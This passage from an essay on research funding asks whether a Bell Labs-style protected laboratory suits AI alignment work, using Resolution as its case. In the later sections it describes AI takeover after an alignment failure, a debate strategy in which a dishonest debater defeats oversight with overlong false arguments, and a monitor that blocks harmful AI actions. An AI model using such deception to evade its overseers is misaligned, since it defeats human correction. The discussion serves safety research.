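Biology provides better evidence. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, with similar scientists who depended on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

Hughes typically appoints a scientist for five years and renews the appointment at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working and start on another. If Hughes ends an appointment, it pays for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and its reviewers often want a lot of preliminary evidence first.

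Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, so the economists needed a fair comparison group. They started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. After removing people with no close match in the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers were most like the investigators'. They then measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments and subtracted one change from the other.

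By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. In a simpler comparison, Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. That is what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks, and it is harder to explain if Hughes had merely picked rising stars.

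The two groups had similar results for the first three years, and the group with more freedom did better only after four or five. A funder who checked at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that the extra freedom had no benefit.

The size of the advantage depends on the comparison group. An MIT News article on the first version of the paper describes a second comparison group of 92 scientists who had a special NIH award for highly promising projects. The Hughes investigators had about as many papers in the top 5% as these scientists, and 50% more in the top 1%.

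Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the scientists whom Hughes considered and turned down, so the selection committee may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway. Hughes investigators also had larger budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar. They received time, money, freedom and good feedback together, so the study can't show which mattered most. The economists also don't know whether the program would work on a larger scale, since Hughes considers only scientists of exceptional promise. Azoulay told MIT News that the study did not settle the topic.

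The comparison tests only part of the Bell Labs model. Hughes investigators stayed at their own universities, so the results don't show whether it helps to gather researchers in one building or put them next to a factory. The investigators also had only limited protection. Manso, who developed the theory behind the study, recommends tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and telling researchers how they are doing along the way. Hughes dropped about 16% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, when their record counted for more. They were much less secure than the scholars at the Institute for Advanced Study, which Hamming thought had ruined good scientists.

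### Later studies of grants

Later research supports the complaint that short grants discourage risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant led to unusually extreme successes or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants were renewed 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. The data are observational, so something else about the risky grants could have put reviewers off. Azoulay and Greenblatt also accept that reviewers may be right to impose some penalty, though they think the actual penalty is probably too large.

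Longer grants may not solve the problem. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at leading American research universities how they would change their work if they received an imaginary grant. They set the amount and length at random, so they could separate the effect of time from that of money, which the Hughes study could not do. Longer grants made professors with tenure more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on those without it. Changing a grant by a realistic 15% to 30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year.

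Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than it affects how the winners behave. Professors may not know what they would really do, though, and even a ten-year grant is very different from a career at Bell Labs. If the conclusion also holds for laboratories, a protected one might succeed mostly by attracting people who already want to take risks. That alone would make it worth building, but only if enough such people exist.

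*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study in which Veugelers and colleagues compared winners of the European Research Council's large competitive grants with unsuccessful applicants. Early-career winners became more likely to do risky research, but the study found no such effect for advanced researchers. This is nearly the opposite of what the American professors predicted about themselves. Perhaps a large, prestigious grant gives a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives an older one, but neither study tests that.

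Bell Labs paid its scientists through a system closer to block funding, in which an institution receives a sum and distributes it internally, than to outside grants. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review mostly critical of competitive grants, nonetheless reports that papers funded by competition tended to be more novel than papers funded by block grants. According to the review, the underlying research was not designed to show cause and effect, and stronger scientists may win more competitions. Overall, patient funding seems to help scientists who have already shown exceptional ability, but there is much less evidence that it would transform an average research group.

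### Why there are so few copies

If Bell Labs had discovered a reliable method, we would expect other companies and countries to have copied it. Large company laboratories were once common, which partly answers this objection. Quartz reports that in the 1960s the chemical company DuPont published more papers in American Chemical Society journals than MIT and Caltech combined. Fortune 500 companies won 47% of *R&D Magazine*'s innovation awards in 1975 but only 6% in 2006. Quartz attributes the decline to the pursuit of shareholder value, which required every division to show immediate profits. If that is right, the laboratories closed because owners stopped paying for them, whether or not the research was good.

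PARC is the most famous successor. Xerox opened it in 1970, and its leaders demanded at least five years without pressure to produce anything commercial. By the end of the decade its researchers had built a networked personal computer with a graphical display and pioneered laser printing. But PARC had other advantages besides this protection. Bob Taylor, who in practice ran its computer science laboratory, had previously funded computing research at ARPA, the American military's research agency, and he recruited from the community that ARPA's grants had created. PARC therefore combined talent, money and good timing, and it is no easier to separate their effects there than at Bell Labs. Xerox failed to sell most of what PARC invented, with the laser printer as the main exception.

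Like Bell Labs, Microsoft Research had a dominant company's profits behind it. Its founders seem to have had PARC in mind more than Bell Labs, and wanted closer ties to the business. It has employed many distinguished computer scientists, but few people claim that its record matches Bell Labs'. This suggests that monopoly profits are not enough to produce such a record, though computing in the 1990s may also have offered fewer opportunities than physics in the 1930s.

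A more recent attempt is Episteme, a research company. In *Bell Labs 2.0?*, published in *Science*, Rogers (2026) describes it as a billionaire-backed effort to free research from bureaucracy and adds that history shows this to be "a tall task". In its announcement, Episteme criticizes universities for avoiding risk and industry for thinking about quarterly profits. It plans to bring scientists together in one place, pay for their work, and help them turn it into businesses. The fields it mentions include fusion, advanced computing and computational neuroscience.

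Episteme names Bell Labs, the Institute for Advanced Study and PARC as its inspirations, but the three differ greatly. Bell Labs served a telephone network, the Institute has no products, and PARC had an owner that didn't know what to do with its inventions. Episteme is copying the freedom and the shared building, but its projects span physics, biology and engineering, and it has nothing like the telephone system to supply its researchers with related problems. If it does well, that will be some evidence that a laboratory can succeed without such a system.

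It will take years to find out. The Arc Institute, which offers biologists money to study whatever they want, was founded only in 2021. When Google created Calico in 2013 to study aging, the new company said it did not expect results for at least ten years. During that time, outsiders had little way of knowing whether its scientists were making slow progress or none.

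## Would the model work with alignment's money, feedback and time?

AT&T's subscribers paid for Bell Labs year after year, and its researchers could see whether a device worked and had decades to improve it. An alignment laboratory founded today would have none of these advantages in the same form. Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a good case for judging how much that matters. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent and aims to find stronger reasons to trust superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone builds it. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies pure mathematics to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, is now Resolution's chief scientist.

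### How Resolution compares with Bell Labs

Resolution's launch announcement does not name Bell Labs, but parts of the founders' plan resemble Kelly's approach there. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A handful of research directors will choose their own research and hire and shape their own teams. Many of the staff will work together in Berkeley, because the founders believe science moves fastest when talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly".

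They expect a partial success in one field to fill a gap in another. For example, debate could have a safe equilibrium (a state in which neither AI debater gains by changing strategy) that ordinary training never reaches. Game theorists could find the equilibrium, and learning theorists could work out whether training reaches it.

The founders warn that separate organizations that share ideas only every six months will get very few cycles before superintelligence arrives. Over three years, they would exchange ideas six times, while colleagues who talk every week would do so about 150 times. That comparison overstates the advantage of weekly contact, since most weeks bring nothing new to discuss. If a useful idea takes a month to work out, colleagues could complete 36 rounds in three years, still six times as many. This is a reason to put researchers together, but a frontier lab can do that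 too.

| Feature | Bell Labs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Telephone revenue and military work | Philanthropy, at first from one funder |
| Staff | 6,000 in 1950 | 40 to 80 planned by 2028 |
| Choice of problems | Long leash, within the needs of the telephone system | Autonomous directors, within alignment |
| Recruits | Many young scientists, whom the Labs trained | Mostly experienced researchers |
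| Test of a result | Whether the device worked | Proofs and small experiments |
| User of a result | AT&T's own factory and network | Other organizations |

Pierce arrived at Bell Labs not knowing what to do and learned from the people around him, but Resolution's founders said at the launch that they did not plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring. They worried that this would leave such people with fewer opportunities. An organization that expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to spend ten years training people.

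The founders give two reasons for staying outside the frontier labs. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they can warn people more loudly from outside ("We might need to yell"). They also think that safety research at the labs has collapsed into too few approaches and that urgent work on current systems would draw them in as well, though they admit the same could happen at Resolution. In *Import AI 461* (2026), Jack Clark also valued Resolution's freedom to raise the alarm about frontier labs, although he co-founded one, Anthropic. Bell Labs is no precedent for this part of the plan, because AT&T did not pay researchers to warn the public about the company, and its managers had even held back the answering machine.

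### Money

In July 2026 Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

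Resolution is well funded for its size. If the base grant lasted three years and paid for an average of 60 people, it would provide $600,000 per person per year. Bell Labs in the early 1980s spent about $280,000 per employee in today's money. Much of Resolution's money will go on computing, so these figures aren't a comparison of salaries, but they suggest that a small alignment laboratory can have plenty of money without a monopoly behind it.

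Resolution has no guarantee of money beyond the $52 million. The conditions on that money concern staff and computers rather than papers or discoveries, which gives researchers some protection from pressure to produce quick results. But Resolution has only one funder so far, and its leaders hope to raise larger sums "once we demonstrate success" with partly automated research. They will need results by then, which Wentworth's Bob would find easier to produce than Alice would.

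Government grants are much smaller. The Alignment Project, a fund created by UK AISI, offers up to £1 million per project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if the 60 projects received all of it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described even the original £15 million as a meaningful addition to the field, and compared it with around $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Project grants of this size can support a good professor for a few years, but not an institution.

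Frontier labs have far more money, and some of it is reaching outsiders. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million to support "independent research and conceptual approaches" outside the labs. Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people enriched by Anthropic's public offering will become large donors. The protected laboratory's independence would then be odd, because its funding would depend on the success of companies it may need to criticize.

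The frontier labs' wealth also makes hiring harder. During the Depression, Kelly had few rivals for the scientists he wanted. Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit norms but says it will not match the equity that frontier labs offer.

Gilliam, who described Bell Labs' long leash and narrow fence, proposes a cheaper arrangement in his newsletter, FreakTakes. He wants more research companies like Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which helped build the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Contracts and grants funded BBN, which chose customers whose needs matched its ambitions. In the 1960s, for example, it took a contract to build an administrative computer system for Massachusetts General Hospital. Its researchers did not care much about hospital administration, but the contract paid for years of work on computers that respond immediately to their users.

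Founders can start such a company with a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas Gilliam says the usual alternative, raising all the money in advance, takes $10 million to $100 million. He guesses that undirected grants covering about 20% of the budget can make the company roughly twice as ambitious. His best evidence is that a few companies of this kind together won more contracts in one year from ARIA, a British research agency, than any British university except one. This shows that a funder wanted to hire them, but ARIA had been funding research for less than two years, which is too short to judge the results.

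Bell Labs did so much military work that it was closer to this arrangement than its reputation suggests. In alignment, governments and AI companies might pay for better ways to test or monitor models, and an organization like BBN could use the income to study how models think. It is hard to imagine a customer for agent foundations. Gilliam accepts that many ambitious ideas have no matching customers, and those ideas most need full protection.

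### Feedback

When Brattain and Bardeen made their amplifier in 1947, they could see that it worked, and the physics would be the same in a telephone exchange. Alignment researchers can study only existing systems, but they want to know how systems much more capable than these will behave.

Irving gave an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, which it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, the good behavior didn't carry over, and it readily wrote racist poems.

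Irving thinks mistakes in alignment give worse feedback than mistakes in capability. At one stage the developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, thought it was superhuman because it did so well against versions of itself. A human player then beat it easily, so they fixed the problem. A mistake of this sort produces a weak system, which developers notice sooner or later. Irving imagines that at the level of superintelligence, 20% of attempts fail on capability and 20% fail on alignment. A capability failure wastes one generation of models, but after an alignment failure the model may take over, leaving no chance to try again.

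This depends on Irving's belief that behavior could change abruptly when systems pass human ability. He says he disagreed about it with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when they both worked at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as it grew. If Amodei is right, tests on today's models are good evidence about later ones, and the best place to do alignment research is wherever the newest models are. But if behavior does change abruptly, the labs could be reassured by their constant experiments and still miss the most important failure.

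Resolution uses proofs in place of a working device. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Researchers can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check one written in Lean, a formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a computer check catches.

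A correct proof can still rest on a poor description of real AI systems. Resolution's founders do not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks, which are what frontier labs train. They plan to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions, then move practice closer to those assumptions and test the predictions in experiments. This gives them two ways to catch a mistake, but neither is as direct as switching on an amplifier to see whether it works.

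Some alignment ideas do fail visibly and cheaply. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate using people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued over a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Barnes found ways for the dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again. Eventually she found a strategy she could not stop, in which the dishonest debater made a false argument so long and complicated that the honest debater could not locate the error. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves might have the same problem.

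Finding an obstacle like this counts as progress, though not the kind a manufacturer could sell. Researchers at RESI likewise want impossibility results, which can show that a problem needs restating. Shannon's information theory is a precedent from Bell Labs. It established a limit on how fast anyone can send messages reliably over a noisy channel, so engineers knew what rate to aim for and stopped trying to exceed it.

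Bell Labs' researchers also worked for a company that would use their findings. No frontier lab has promised to use Resolution's findings, and the founders say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how the labs train their largest models. Irving plans to show in a small experiment or a simplified mathematical setting that one training method fails and another works, then persuade a lab to try the better one on its own systems. He told 80,000 Hours that the labs used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still don't. Governments could also use the findings to decide when to slow development, but Irving found while at AISI that some of them listened more readily to another government than to a nonprofit.

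In *Introducing LawZero* (2025), Bengio said he was founding the nonprofit to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". Its main project is a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals or taking actions of its own. A company could use it to check another AI system's proposed actions and block those likely to cause harm. This is at least a recognizable product, and people could test how well it spots dangerous actions. But companies would have to install it, and they might refuse if it made their own products slower or less useful.

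### Time

The transistor took about ten years. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he says it could take ten and hopes it will take ten or twenty. He thinks the main uncertainty is how quickly AI systems will improve at tasks with no checkable answer, such as planning or running a company. He expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent system, so founders can't wait for the forecasts to agree. If his central forecast is right, a new laboratory would have less time than the Hughes investigators needed to pull ahead of their peers.

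The best-known reply is Vladimir Nesov's short forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025). Nesov argued that people should still work on theories that would take them decades to finish, because AI systems may soon be able to continue the work. Somebody will have to tell those systems what to study, and a partly developed theory lets people give specific directions rather than rely as much on the AI's judgment. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations, which has few short-term uses.

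Something similar happened at Bell Labs when Frenkiel and Porter took up a memo on cellular telephony that colleagues had written 19 years earlier. But they could see what the memo was for, and their employer wanted the result.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI researchers will pursue a theory only if someone in charge of them thinks it is worthwhile, so work that lab leaders don't respect may be wasted. He therefore advised researchers to build credibility and agree on a theory of change, meaning how their results would affect what people build. Following this advice would bring back much of the pressure that protection was meant to remove, because the researchers would again have to impress the labs.

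Wentworth disagreed. He wrote that no lab keeps its best models private for long, so outsiders can use nearly the best AI systems on whatever problem they like. Another commenter objected that the labs would have far more computing power, and Wentworth answered that outsiders need only one lab to sell access. But in a further reply, someone pointed out that labs might stop selling their best models if these became too useful for cyberattacks. If progress speeds up, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with much weaker tools. When Resolution launched, its founders already expected labs to hold back some of their strongest models for long periods and to want good security from anyone who borrowed them. They want a large organization partly so that it can pay for that security.

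Charbel-Raphaël, another participant, accepted that an unfinished theory is better than nothing but estimated that short timelines make it about a tenth as useful. Working on it also takes time away from making current systems safer, and a mistaken theory could send later AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it let them carry on as before. He gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and even if it is right, it wouldn't be enough to decide what to work on. Suppose a theory would be worth 100 points if people had time to finish it, and so 10 points on short timelines. It would still be better than a monitoring tool worth 5, but worse than one worth 20.

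Longer timelines may deserve attention even from people who think them less likely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, separates the probability of a timeline from its leverage, meaning the good that someone could do if it came true. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years.

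Within that range, researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage if automation comes early, and funders have the most if it comes late. Money is harder to use well in a hurry, because new organizations take time to hire and train people. With a few more years, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

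By this reasoning, donors have more reason to fund a new Bell Labs than experienced researchers have to join it, and the laboratory needs both. The estimates rest on uncertain judgments, including about China's future influence, but they show why a two-year forecast doesn't automatically rule out a ten-year institution.

### Automated alignment research

Resolution is trying to fit more research into the time available by having AI systems do much of the mathematics, programming and experiments. Its founders point to AI systems becoming good enough at coding since late 2025 to run experiments on their own, and beginning to settle open problems in mathematics in 2026. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof has a clear test of success.

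The first large result came in September 2026. Resolution used AI to translate into Lean Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on removing singularities, such as sharp points and crossings, from geometric shapes. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that the main stage took a week and produced roughly 600,000 lines of code. It used about $135,000 of AI computing, and a researcher intervened about 30 times. The theorem matters to singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a model's training errors to how well the model handles new cases.

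The speed is impressive, but the AI system was translating a known result, with later extensions, into a language a computer could check. Kelly would have classed such a task as scheduled development. Resolution calls it groundwork and has not reported that it made any AI system safer.

The founders say that finding good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and AI systems do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. Irving hopes the missing definitions will turn out to be fairly simple, since few people have looked for them, and thinks some could yield progress within six months or a year. If alignment needs decades of deep theory instead, he expects to be in trouble. He also co-wrote a paper called *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and he worries that researchers could automate experiments on current systems without automating the thinking needed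 to see where those experiments will mislead them.

Resolution has also hired people who doubt that the plan will work in time. In September 2026 Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni formed an agent foundations team there. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Gillen wrote that their work, like most AI safety work, was "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it was generally more important. They joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their research, though Gillen was not sure how much it would help. He also wrote that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution, which suggests that the promised autonomy is real. The team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, as Bell Labs might have done.
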